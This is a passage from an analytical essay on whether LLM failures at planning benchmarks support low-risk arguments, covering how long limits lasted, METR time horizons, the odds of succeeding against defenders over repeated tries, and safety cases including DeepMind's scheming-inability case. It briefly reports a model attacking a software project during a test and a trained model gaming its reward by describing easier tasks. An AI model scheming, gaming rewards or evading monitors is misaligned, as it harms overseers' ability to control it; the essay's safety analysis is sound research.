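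A bad design doesn't lower *A*, because anyone can stop using it, but it can lower the success rate a tester reports. Someone who had tried GPT-4o only as an agent would have reported at most 40%, about half of what a simple prompt could get. Results also depend on who uses the model. A company that installs an off-the-shelf agent may get 40%, while a skilled team willing to try many designs will get closer to *A*. An argument that the model is safe in anyone's hands therefore has to cover the skilled team.

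## How long measured planning limits have lasted

If a skilled team tries everything it can think of and a model still fails to plan, that is decent support for the Bound premise, but only for the models available at the time. The argument for low risk also needs Persistence, the premise that the limit will last. Planning is a good test of Persistence because researchers have reported failures since 2022 and have repeated several of the tests on newer models.

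### Seven limits and their dates

The table below counts a limit as broken when a model first solves at least half of the tasks without tools or a checker. This rule is crude, and a different threshold could change the dates. The table gives the number of months from the first report of the failure to that model's release.

Two of the tests involve everyday planning. In TravelPlanner, a model is given data on flights, hotels and restaurants and must produce a three- to seven-day itinerary that follows a traveller's instructions. NATURAL PLAN, from Google, includes calendar scheduling (finding a time when everyone can meet) and trip planning (ordering a list of cities when direct flights connect only some of them). Valmeekam and colleagues class these tasks as scheduling, which is generally easier than planning. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports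 the two GPT-4o scores as baselines.

| Limit | First report | Early score | First model to solve half | Months | Best later score | Same test set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Blocksworld | June 2022 | 35% (GPT-4) | Claude 3 Opus, March 2024 | 21 | 98% (o1-preview) | Yes |
| Mystery Blocksworld | By May 2023 | 4% (GPT-4) | o1-preview, September 2024 | 16 | 97% (Gemini 3 Flash) | Last score from a sample |
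| Long Blocksworld plans | September 2024 | 24% (o1-preview) | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 14 | 78% (Gemini 3 Pro) | No |
| NATURAL PLAN, calendar | June 2024 | 34% (GPT-4o) | o1-mini, September 2024 | 3 | 94% (o1-mini) | Different samples |
| NATURAL PLAN, trips | June 2024 | 8% (GPT-4o) | Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | 18 | 98% (Gemini 3 Flash) | Different samples and grading |
| TravelPlanner | February 2024 | 4% (GPT-4 Turbo) | **Not broken** by September 2024 | 7+ | 10% (o1-preview) | Yes |
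| Sokoban | October 2024 | 13% (o1-preview) | **Not broken** by February 2026 | 16+ | 33% (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro) | No |

Five of the seven limits broke, after 3 to 21 months. Some may have broken earlier, since an untested model could have solved half the tasks first. Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the first half of 2025, solved 21 of the 45 competition Blocksworld tasks in one version of Corrêa and colleagues' study and 28 in the other, so it may have passed the halfway mark months before Gemini 3 Pro. Under a stricter rule, where a limit breaks only when a model solves 90% of the tasks, the small Blocksworld limit lasted 27 months and the Mystery Blocksworld limit up to 31.

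The TravelPlanner score is two years old and is no guide to current models. Even then, the limit applied only to a model working alone, because Valmeekam and colleagues got o1-preview to 65% by adding a checker. Sokoban is a better example of a lasting limit, although solving half the tasks is a demanding standard, since the best classical planner solved only 22 of the 45, against 15 for the best language models.

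GPT-5.4 solved 5% of the trip-planning tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash solved 98%. La Malfa and colleagues found that the benchmark's answer key counts a travel day as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini count it only in the city of departure. GPT-5.4's score probably reflects the same difference in counting more than an inability to order cities, so a score can stay low even after models have overcome the limit it once measured.

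Researchers also keep finding new failures. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) includes runs from June to September 2026 on Satellite, a competition domain in which satellites turn, calibrate their instruments and take images. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro each produced valid plans only 39% of the time.

That 39% is an average over four kinds of prompt that gave very different results. Across all eight models in the study, 57% of the plans were valid when the prompt was in PDDL and 3% when it was in English without an example. The other five models solved almost nothing, so the three strong ones must together have done better than 57% with PDDL. These figures leave out plans that timed out or that the researchers' software couldn't read, about a third of the total across the study. In 2024, ordinary models had done better with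 English than with PDDL. A tester who still used English for that reason in 2026 would have reported a limit on Satellite that switching to PDDL largely removes.

### What moved the scores

Three explanations are plausible: reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, more computation per answer, and training on similar tasks. They can all be true at once.

Planning suits reinforcement learning unusually well because a program can generate any number of tasks and a validator can mark each plan automatically. Training can then favour text that led to valid plans. DeepSeek V3 and R1 share a base model, so the difference between them is good evidence that this kind of training matters. Corrêa and colleagues think such training probably also caused the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, but OpenAI has not published enough to confirm this.

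Zhang and colleagues tried the method on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model turned English descriptions into PDDL, and its reward depended on whether the planner Fast Downward could solve the resulting problem. It also learned to predict whether the planner would succeed and to repair files that failed. After training, the system solved an average of 70.8% of tasks across four domains, compared with 35.5% for the older LLM+P method using the much larger GPT-4o.

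The planner did the searching in both systems, so the model improved at describing tasks rather than at planning. The experiment also shows a weakness of automatic rewards, since a model can earn this one by describing an easier task than the one it received. Zhang and colleagues put the rate of such drift at 6.4%. Still, a developer can cheaply train against a planning limit once a program can mark the answers. Limits may last longer on tasks that no program can mark, such as persuading someone, but the table contains no evidence about those tasks.

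The clearest evidence that extra computation can raise scores comes from running the same model with different settings. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested models on mazes. GPT-5.5 solved 15% with reasoning off and 92% with reasoning set to low, and GPT-5.4 gained 73 percentage points from the same change. Training can't explain these gains, because nobody retrained the models between runs. But extra computation didn't help Claude Opus 4.6, which stayed between 2% and 6%, or Claude Sonnet 4.6, which fell from 6% to 2%.

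Extra computation helps only if a model can use it. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares two 32-billion-parameter models on Mystery Blocksworld. One, which DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's reasoning text, solved 8% of the tasks, so imitating long reasoning was apparently not enough. The other, QwQ-32B, has the same base model but was trained with reinforcement learning. It did very well, typically writing 15,000 to 20,000 tokens for each task it solved.

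Training on similar tasks is the hardest of the three to assess, because companies don't publish their training data. Corrêa and colleagues found indirect evidence in the intermediate text of Gemini 3.1 Pro. When random strings replaced the names, the model often still recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban or Transport, but it never recognised Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner. It solved seven fewer tasks in each group after the change, going from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition were keeping its score up, the loss should have been much larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

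Armony and colleagues tried to repair models' incorrect plans with simple edits, such as swapping object names throughout or moving the first few actions to the end. If such an edit works, the model had probably written a good plan for a different problem. On tasks that need six actions, the edits raised the success rate of 2025 models by 13.5% but did not improve that of 2026 models. The newer models seem to rely less on adapting remembered plans.

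Neither result rules out that developers trained their models on thousands of generated planning tasks. Such training would be cheap, and it would raise scores without the model having memorised any answers. The gains would then be weaker evidence of better planning in general. They still wouldn't support Persistence, though, because a limit that such training can remove is not lasting.

### Tests built where models fail

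Researchers rarely publish a new test that models already pass. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that the best models start at 0.1% to 10% on a new benchmark. It cites Ofir Press, who created the coding test SWE-bench, for the idea of questions so hard that models three times better would still score zero. When a score starts near zero, any large change has to be an increase.

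Building a test from tasks that one model failed can make another model look better when it isn't. Suppose two equally good models each solve a random half of a large pool of tasks, and someone builds a test from the tasks the first model failed. The first model scores 0% on this test and the second scores about 50%. Real models fail on many of the same tasks, so the effect is smaller in practice. It can't explain a rise from 4% to 97% on Mystery Blocksworld, where a whole series of models had failed.

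The same pattern appears well beyond planning. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) reports that at least one family of models had scored 80% or more on nearly every pre-2025 reasoning benchmark it examined. In a collection of published limits, most of the old ones will therefore no longer hold. But such a collection leaves out tasks that models could do from the start, which makes limits look longer-lived than they are. It probably also leaves out some hard tasks that researchers stopped testing because nothing changed, which makes limits look shorter-lived. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

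Leaked answers are probably not the main reason that benchmarks become saturated, or unable to separate the best models reliably. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) compared 60 benchmarks and found that keeping the test set private had little effect on saturation, while age strongly predicted it. If leaks were the main cause, private tests should have become saturated less often.

### Old models in new papers

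A paper's date can make a limit look more recent than it is. In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues published results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, and Debnath and colleagues published results for Qwen 2.5-72B. By then, the GPT-4o version was 26 months old and the Qwen model was 25 months old. Slow publication explains only part of this gap. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately chose ordinary models because the prompting methods they were testing were designed for them. They used a newer model, GPT-5, only to write the task descriptions.

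Three studies have measured this delay in other fields. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) compared the publication date of each of 5,775 medical papers with the release date of the newest model it named. The average gap grew from about 4 months in early 2023 to 18 months in mid-2026. The gap was typically 3 months for preprints and 21 months for randomised trials.

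Trials lagged further behind than other papers because they more often tested discontinued model families (62% of trials did, compared with 16% of preprints). Among papers that named a family still in active development, trials were no further behind than the rest. Only 22 trials had tested a current family, so the time trials take may still contribute to the lag, but a good part of it seems avoidable.

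*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) reports a median age of 281 days across 40 papers from many fields, with medians of 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. Only three of the 40 clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model. Iacono chose the papers for variety rather than at random, so the medians describe only these papers.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured the gap between the models tested in papers and the best ones available, using capability instead of time. It covered medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and scored models on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. The typical paper's model was 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of testing, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about four points a year.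 Most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave one, the gap was only 3.52 points.

They also estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Only 21% of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was on or off. That setting changed GPT-5.5's score on the mazes from 15% to 92%. None of the three studies covers planning research, where preprints are common and the usual delay may well be shorter.

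### A formula for how long a limit lasts

A simple model makes these considerations easier to combine. Suppose that limits of a given kind have a median life of *M* months, so that half of them break within that time, and that the risk of breaking is the same every month. The chance that a limit lasts at least *T* months is then

*P*(*T*) = 2^(−*T*/*M*).

Each further *M* months halves the chance. These are some results, all of them illustrative:

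| Median life *M* | Lasts 6 months | Lasts 12 months | Lasts 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 71% | 50% | 13% |
| 24 months | 84% | 71% | 35% |
| 48 months | 92% | 84% | 59% |

A limit's lifetime starts when researchers test the best models of the time, not when their paper comes out. If *M* is 24 and the paper appears 18 months after the test, the limit has a 59% chance of still holding at publication and a 42% chance of holding a year later. With a delay of 3 months, those chances are 92% and 65%.

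The seven limits in the first table give a rough estimate of *M*. Together, researchers had observed them for 95 months by the time they broke or the tests stopped, and five broke. Under the constant-risk assumption, the best estimate is

*M* ≈ 0.693 × 95 / 5 ≈ 13 months,

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. With only five breaks, the 95% range runs from about 6 to 40 months. The chance of a limit lasting one year could then be anything from 25% to 81%.

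Even that range is too narrow, because the five breaks were not independent. Claude 3 Opus broke one limit, the o1 models broke two and the Gemini 3 family broke two, so the breaks are closer to three independent events than five. The result also depends on which limits are included and on the 50% line, and a different reasonable choice of either could easily move it by several months.

A single *M* is also wrong if the rate of progress changes. If *M* is 24 for one year and 12 for the next, the chance of lasting both years is 2^(−0.5 − 1), or 35%, whereas a constant *M* of 24 would give 50%. Iacono uses "half-lives" only as a metaphor and declines to estimate a general rate of decay because different claims age differently. That is a fair objection to using one *M* for every claim. A finding about how people trust a chatbot may outlast several models, while a claim that models cannot do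 something is among the most likely to become outdated.

Mystery Blocksworld is a useful test of the formula because its scores stayed flat until o1-preview. Someone who extended the trend line in August 2024 would have forecast another year of failure. The formula avoids that mistake, because under it a limit that has held for 15 months is no safer in the next month than a new one. But it couldn't have predicted the jump either. It also gives no weight to long survival, which is some evidence that a particular limit is hard to overcome.

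### Whether training methods will change again

A defender of Persistence can object that the jump on Mystery Blocksworld came from a change in training method that nobody outside OpenAI could have forecast. Because such inventions are unpredictable, the defender can argue, we shouldn't assume that another is coming. Without them, limits can look fairly durable. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* reports that GPT-4.1, an ordinary model released seven months after o1-preview, still solved only 18% of Mystery tasks when told to reason step by step.

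The objection is right that the record gives no usable rate for such changes. If o1's training was the only one between June 2022 and December 2026, that is one event in four and a half years, which is statistically consistent with true rates anywhere from one every ten months to one every 178 years. It doesn't support a rate of zero. Saying that the limits will persist is a prediction, and someone who can't estimate the chance of a new method can't assume that there won't be one.

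Models have also passed measured limits without any new method. Claude 3 Opus, an ordinary non-reasoning model, solved more than half of small Blocksworld problems before o1 existed, and GPT-4.1 solved 92% of similar tasks with step-by-step prompting. Models of the same broad kind as o1 passed the limits on long plans and trip planning more than a year after o1. The best score on the disguised competition tasks rose by half between GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both reasoning models.

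The two sources of change can be separated in the formula. Suppose, using made-up but not extreme numbers, that steady improvement alone gives a limit a median life of 36 months, and that each year also brings a 10% chance of a new method that breaks it. The limit then has a 71% chance of lasting one year and a 36% chance of lasting three. Accepting the objection completely means setting the 10% to zero, which raises those chances to 79% and 50%, so the limit is still as likely as not to break within three years.

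## Whether harm requires the kind of planning that is tested

Even if a planning limit lasts for decades, it supports the argument for low risk only if the harm requires the missing ability. This is the Relevance premise. Carlsmith listed agentic planning among the properties of a dangerous system, but his term includes carrying out the plans, and most planning tests measure something narrower. His list therefore gives the premise less support than it first appears to.

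### Written plans and agents

In PlanBench, a model writes one complete plan from a single prompt, and a checker then examines the plan. The model can't test actions as it plans, and it gets no feedback if one is wrong. An agent, meaning a language model that software connects to tools such as a browser or a command line, receives the result of each action before choosing the next.

Suppose a job takes 100 actions and the model gets 1% of them wrong. A plan written in advance then succeeds with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Now suppose the same model acts step by step. It still gets 1% of its actions wrong, but it notices and repairs nine errors out of ten. Only 0.1% of its actions then leave an unrepaired error, so its chance of finishing the job is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

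The gain disappears if the agent can't see its errors or can't undo them. Agents did worse than plan writers in tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, who ended an agent's run at its first forbidden action because such an action might be unsafe or illegal in a deployed system. That rule is reasonable for a chemical plant, but on a command line, a forbidden command usually produces only an error message, and the agent can try something else.

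Planning tests are also easier than real situations in some ways. The task description lists every action and its effects, nothing changes unless the solver acts, and nobody works against the solver. Someone trying to do harm has to find out which actions are possible and deal with people who react. So a high score on competition tasks, like a low one, is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is.

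The most direct test of Relevance would be to score many models on both planning tasks and agent tasks and see whether the scores correlate. It isn't clear that anyone has published such a study. The study would have to compare models of similar general ability, because newer models tend to do better at nearly everything, and that alone would produce a correlation.

### METR's measurements of task length

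METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, comes much closer to measuring what agents do. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. Agents with tools then attempt each task several times. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

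METR fits a curve for each model. The chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t* is

*P* = σ(β(ln *h* − ln *t*)),

where σ again turns any number into a probability, β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model should succeed half the time. The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

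With a time horizon *h* of 12 hours and β at 0.6, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes. On a 40-hour task it still succeeds about 33% of the time, if the curve holds at that length. Someone who can tolerate a few failures can therefore use a model for tasks well beyond its time horizon.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. METR's headline figures use a 50% success threshold, so "finish" probably means succeeding about half the time.

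The error range on such figures is wide. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the test set had few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long people would take on them. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set, and the November update added longer tasks.

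A March analysis by METR (2026) shows how much a model's measured time horizon depends on fairly ordinary choices. Excluding public tasks cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Surprisingly, counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved also lowers the 12-hour estimate, to 9 hours, because the model's occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches the 50% line later. At the 80% threshold, the same change nearly doubles the horizon, to just over two hours.

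Most of the alternatives METR tried lower the 50% horizons of recent models, but ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

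With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. Even the full interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, equals only about 13 months. The uncertainty therefore matters a lot when deciding whether to release a particular model next week, but much less when writing a law meant to last ten years.

However, multiplying task length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that it does. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were only slightly harder for the models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

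A planning-style score can be a poor predictor of agent work. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon that METR had measured, yet it failed nearly all of the mazes in *From Pixels to BFS*. GPT-5.5 solved most of them. Opus 4.6 may have had trouble reading the mazes rather than finding a route, and results from one model can't establish how maze scores and agent work are related in general. Still, anyone who had inferred from the mazes that Opus 4.6 couldn't do long software tasks would have been wrong.

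### Judgment and real work

METR's tasks are much tidier than most jobs, and current models have limits on messier work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own work tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

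In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues that extrapolations of METR's measure greatly overstate what models do in practice. He compares the extrapolations with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own internal use of AI. One extrapolation puts the 80% horizon in September 2026 at 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its internal work, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.

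The ratio of 133 exaggerates the gap, because it falls to 33 when Naam compares the same models. The 26.7-hour figure is also an extrapolation from Epoch AI's general capabilities index, not a METR measurement. Some of the real tasks may have been impossible for anyone, as Naam discusses. But even a factor of 33 is far more than the choices in METR's analysis could explain, so he is probably right that success on tidy tasks carries over poorly to messy ones.

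A sceptic about AI risk has better evidence here than in Blocksworld, because the models are current and the work is realistic. Its relevance still depends on the harm. An employer may reject a report because it shows poor judgment about what matters. A fraudulent email needs very little of that judgment, but a takeover would presumably need a lot.

### When a person supplies the plan

A fraudster may know exactly how his scheme works but not speak his victims' language. If he chooses whom to contact and what to do when somebody becomes suspicious, and a model writes the messages, the model needs almost no ability to plan. The risk depends on whether the model can do steps that the fraudster couldn't do himself, or could do only slowly, and a planning test with coloured blocks doesn't measure that.

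A person can also get around a limit on long tasks by dividing the work. If a 40-hour project splits into 40 one-hour pieces and a model completes each piece 80% of the time, the model working alone would complete all 40 in a row with a probability of 0.8⁴⁰, about one in 7,500. If a person checks each piece and reruns the failures, the project takes about 50 runs on average, assuming each rerun still has an 80% chance of success. METR deliberately chooses tasks that don't split up easily, so the model's weakness on long tasks hardly matters only if the person understands the project well enough to divide it.

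The harder case is a person who doesn't know how to proceed and asks the model for the plan as well. A model's inability to plan protects against this person only if the plan has to be new. If someone has already published a workable method, a model that only retrieves can pass it on, and the retrieval view gives no reason to expect the model to fail.

### When the model pursues the goal itself

The kind of planning that is tested is most plausibly relevant to harm when nobody is directing the model. To pursue a harmful goal over hundreds of steps, a model has to keep the goal in view, use each result to work out where it stands, and change course when something goes wrong. Baum's "strategizing" adds intelligent opponents, and in many cases the model would also have to avoid notice. A system that could do none of this would be unlikely to cause harm on its own initiative.

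Causing harm doesn't require a complete plan in advance. People who run long projects usually have to change their plans within the first month, and an agent can look ahead a few steps at a time, or write a search program when a subproblem needs one. An agent's failure to list 40 correct moves from memory is poor evidence that it can't make 40 correct moves while watching the board. Performance on long agent tasks is better evidence, and models now do far better on those tasks than they did even at the start of 2026.

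METR's tasks leave out much of what this kind of harm would require. Nobody tries to stop the agent, and it has no reason to hide. A model could have a week-long horizon on such tasks and still fail quickly against a competent security team. It could also do considerable damage long before it could take over anything. A current model has already engaged in misconduct. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

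To support an inability argument here, agent tests therefore have to be harder, with defenders who respond and testers who have tried seriously to get the model's best performance. If a model failed such tests, the failure would bear directly on whether it could cause the harm. The result would still be a measured limit, with the same problems of elicitation and persistence as the others.

### When a bad plan is the danger

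Suppose an operator puts a model in charge of the valves in a chemical plant. The model has no harmful goal, and nobody is misusing it. It writes a plan whose ninth action is unsafe at that point in the sequence, and the plant carries it out. Planning tests are directly relevant here because they check whether each action is allowed at its point in the plan. But a low score is a reason to worry more in this case, which reverses the argument that poor planning means low risk.

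Writing about o1-preview, Valmeekam and colleagues warned that a general reasoning system can't be deployed in safety-critical settings "if it continues to confidently make incorrect plans". They also mentioned "non-ergodic" settings, where some mistakes are impossible to recover from, so a good average gives little assurance of safety. Of the 100 Blocksworld tasks that had no solution, o1-preview answered 54 with a full plan, which was necessarily wrong. When the names were random strings, the share rose to 79%.

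The opposite mistake, calling a solvable task impossible, can be just as serious, and o1-preview sometimes made it. Valmeekam and colleagues give the example of network security, where an analyst may want to certify that no plan of attack exists. The same mistake there would mean declaring a vulnerable system safe.

What this kind of harm needs from the model is enough competence for somebody to trust it. Nobody would have given GPT-3 control of a chemical plant. The expected number of bad plans that get through is

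*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*),

where *N* is the number of plans people use, *e* the share that are wrong and *c* the share of wrong plans that checks catch. Say the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and people respond by using 100,000 plans a year instead of 1,000. The number of wrong plans before any checks rises from 100 to 1,000. Better planning makes each plan safer, but it can still increase the total harm if people extend their trust faster than the errors decline.

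A sound validator brings *c* close to 1 where someone has described the actions correctly. Without a correct description, the operator depends on the model being right every time, and even the strongest models in Kelly and colleagues' consistency test sometimes failed.

### Repeated attempts

How much protection weak planning gives also depends on what happens after a failure. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success on each try. If it can make 50 independent tries at no cost, the chance that at least one succeeds is

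1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

Now suppose that each failure has a 50% chance of ending the whole effort, because someone notices and shuts the model down or fixes the weakness. In general, let *p* be the chance of success on each try, *q* the chance that a failure ends the effort, and *n* the maximum number of tries. A try fails and leaves the model free to continue with probability *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and the chance of eventual success is

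*p*(1 − *rⁿ*) / (1 − *r*).

For *p* = 5% and *q* = 50%, this comes to about 10%, however large *n* is. The table shows the result for other values, with up to 50 tries:

| Success per try | Failures have no consequences | 10% of failures end the effort | 50% of failures end the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 9% | 2% |
| 5% | 92% | 34% | 10% |
| 20% | Almost 100% | 71% | 33% |
| 50% | Almost 100% | 91% | 67% |

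Weak planning reduces risk most where people notice failures and act on them. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can fail repeatedly without consequences, so a model that succeeds on 5% of tries is nearly as useful as one that succeeds on 20%. Against a closely watched live system, the same improvement from 5% to 20% more than triples the chance of eventually succeeding, from 10% to 33%. Weak planning protects less when defenders notice failures but don't act on them. If they notice 60% of failures but act on only half of those, *q*, the share of failures they act on, is 30%, and a model with a 5% chance per try eventually succeeds about 15% of the time.

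The 92% figure assumes that the tries are independent, which they often aren't. METR found that on tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed ones. In the extreme case, a 5% success rate could mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, so 50 tries at each task would still solve only 5% of them.

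Stopping one effort may also leave others running. If 20 people separately use the same model against different targets, and each has a 10% chance of eventually succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%. The protection is much stronger if the developer blocks that use of the model for everyone after the first failure anyone notices. A company can do this with a model on its own servers, but not with one whose weights people have already downloaded.

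## How safety frameworks rely on evidence of inability

AI companies also argue from what their models can't do, but they spell out more of the steps than the people who reasoned from block stacking. The argument is usually part of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain that a safety case assumes the system is unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it isn't. The popular argument from planning failure, by contrast, treats a model's failure on a test as reassuring without requiring anyone to show that the test was good.

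### The six steps of an inability argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out a standard structure for inability arguments. The conclusion is very strong. It states that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if the developer published the model and removed every restriction on it. Much of the work falls to a red team, meaning testers who look for ways to cause harm. Each step supports one or more of the premises in the argument from planning failure:

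| Step | What the developer has to show | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The red team has identified strategies by which users or the AI itself could cause the harm | Relevance |
| 2 | It has designed safe "proxy tasks", and a system that fails them could not carry out those strategies | Relevance |
| 3 | The system fails the proxy tasks, even after fine-tuning on them | Measurement |
| 4 | Fine-tuning reliably brings out the system's ability to do the tasks | Bound |
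| 5 | The system will keep failing them throughout the deployment window, even if it learns or people modify it | Persistence |
| 6 | The red team is good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with users and the AI | Relevance and Bound |

Fine-tuning here means further training on the proxy task itself. Clymer and colleagues prefer supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from human demonstrations, because a model that still fails after seeing how to do a task probably can't do it. Failure after reinforcement learning is weaker evidence, since that method can only reward successes the model happens to produce. Failure after demonstrations can still mislead, because the model may be able to do the task in a different way from the one shown, the examples may be too few, or an advanced system might resist the training. In most planning studies, the researchers only varied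 the prompt and didn't fine-tune the model.

The deployment window is the period during which the system operates in a stated setting. The developer must show that the chance of a catastrophe within the window is below an acceptable level, such as 0.1%, and needs a new assessment to extend the window. This gives Persistence an end date, which the popular argument lacks.

Clymer and colleagues describe two ways to support the claim that the model will stay incapable for that long. The developer can keep testing the model after release and withdraw it if it improves, but this works only if nobody else has a copy. If others do, the developer has to forecast how much people could improve the model and show a safety margin larger than that. The developer can measure this margin by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task, because a model that fails those too is further from being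 able to do the task itself.

They judged that this kind of argument can give high confidence but extends poorly to more powerful systems. An AI that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. They therefore expected developers to move from inability to "control", where monitoring and other restrictions stop a system from causing harm it might otherwise be able to cause.

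### A worked example from cybersecurity

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies the steps to hacking. The argument is meant to show that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

They begin with a "risk model", which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a technical person with no security expertise uses the AI to find or exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The risk is unacceptable if the AI makes this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice, the next level up.

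Nobody can safely test this on a real power grid, so the proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. Separate sets of challenges test finding weaknesses and exploiting them. A program can mark the answers by checking whether the solver found the string. To judge which score would be worrying, the developer also needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do without the AI.

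Suppose, with made-up scores, that non-experts solve 10% of the challenges using only an internet search, and apprentices solve 40%. If non-experts with the model solve 25%, the claim holds, because they are still 15 points below the apprentices. If someone then builds a tool around the model that raises their score to 45%, the claim fails, although the model has not changed.

Goemans and colleagues therefore call for thorough elicitation. When the threat includes the most capable attackers, testers should add tools, write software around the model and fine-tune it until the remaining failures look genuine and further work brings little improvement. They should also watch public leaderboards for new techniques. Even then, a national intelligence agency might have better training data than the testers. A cautious threshold allows for this, because the model can improve somewhat after the test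 without becoming dangerous.

The developer doesn't have to test every risk model. Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the easiest ones, reasoning that a model that can't help with a basic attack is unlikely to help with a harder one. That inference is reasonable for people but less safe for language models, whose strengths are uneven, as Claude Opus 4.6's maze results showed.

The template also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Since no one can write a proxy task for these, the developer promises to watch for them after release, revise the safety case if one appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues point out that harm might occur before anyone can respond, and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product.

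### Weaknesses in Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not scheme, which means covertly pursue goals that the developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the case in April 2026. In August, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) asked whether an imaginary robot manufacturer could rely on the case when using Gemini 2.5 to write code, and listed eleven weaknesses in the inability argument.

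DeepMind argued that a scheming AI would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and basic situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in. If that is right, the model is safe if it lacks either one. Suppose each of the two inability claims has an 80% chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is true is

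1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96%.

But DeepMind supported both claims with the same method, a set of proxy tasks, and the August list includes this as a serious weakness. If anything that made one set of tests misleading also made the other misleading, the chance would be only 80%.

Several other weaknesses concern Relevance. An AI might cause harm without stealth. In the April review, Barrett and colleagues gave two examples of severe damage that involved none. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. An AI might also use strategies that no human would, and it may have far more opportunities to act than a human employee does. Or it might try one configuration after another until something worked, without understanding its situation.

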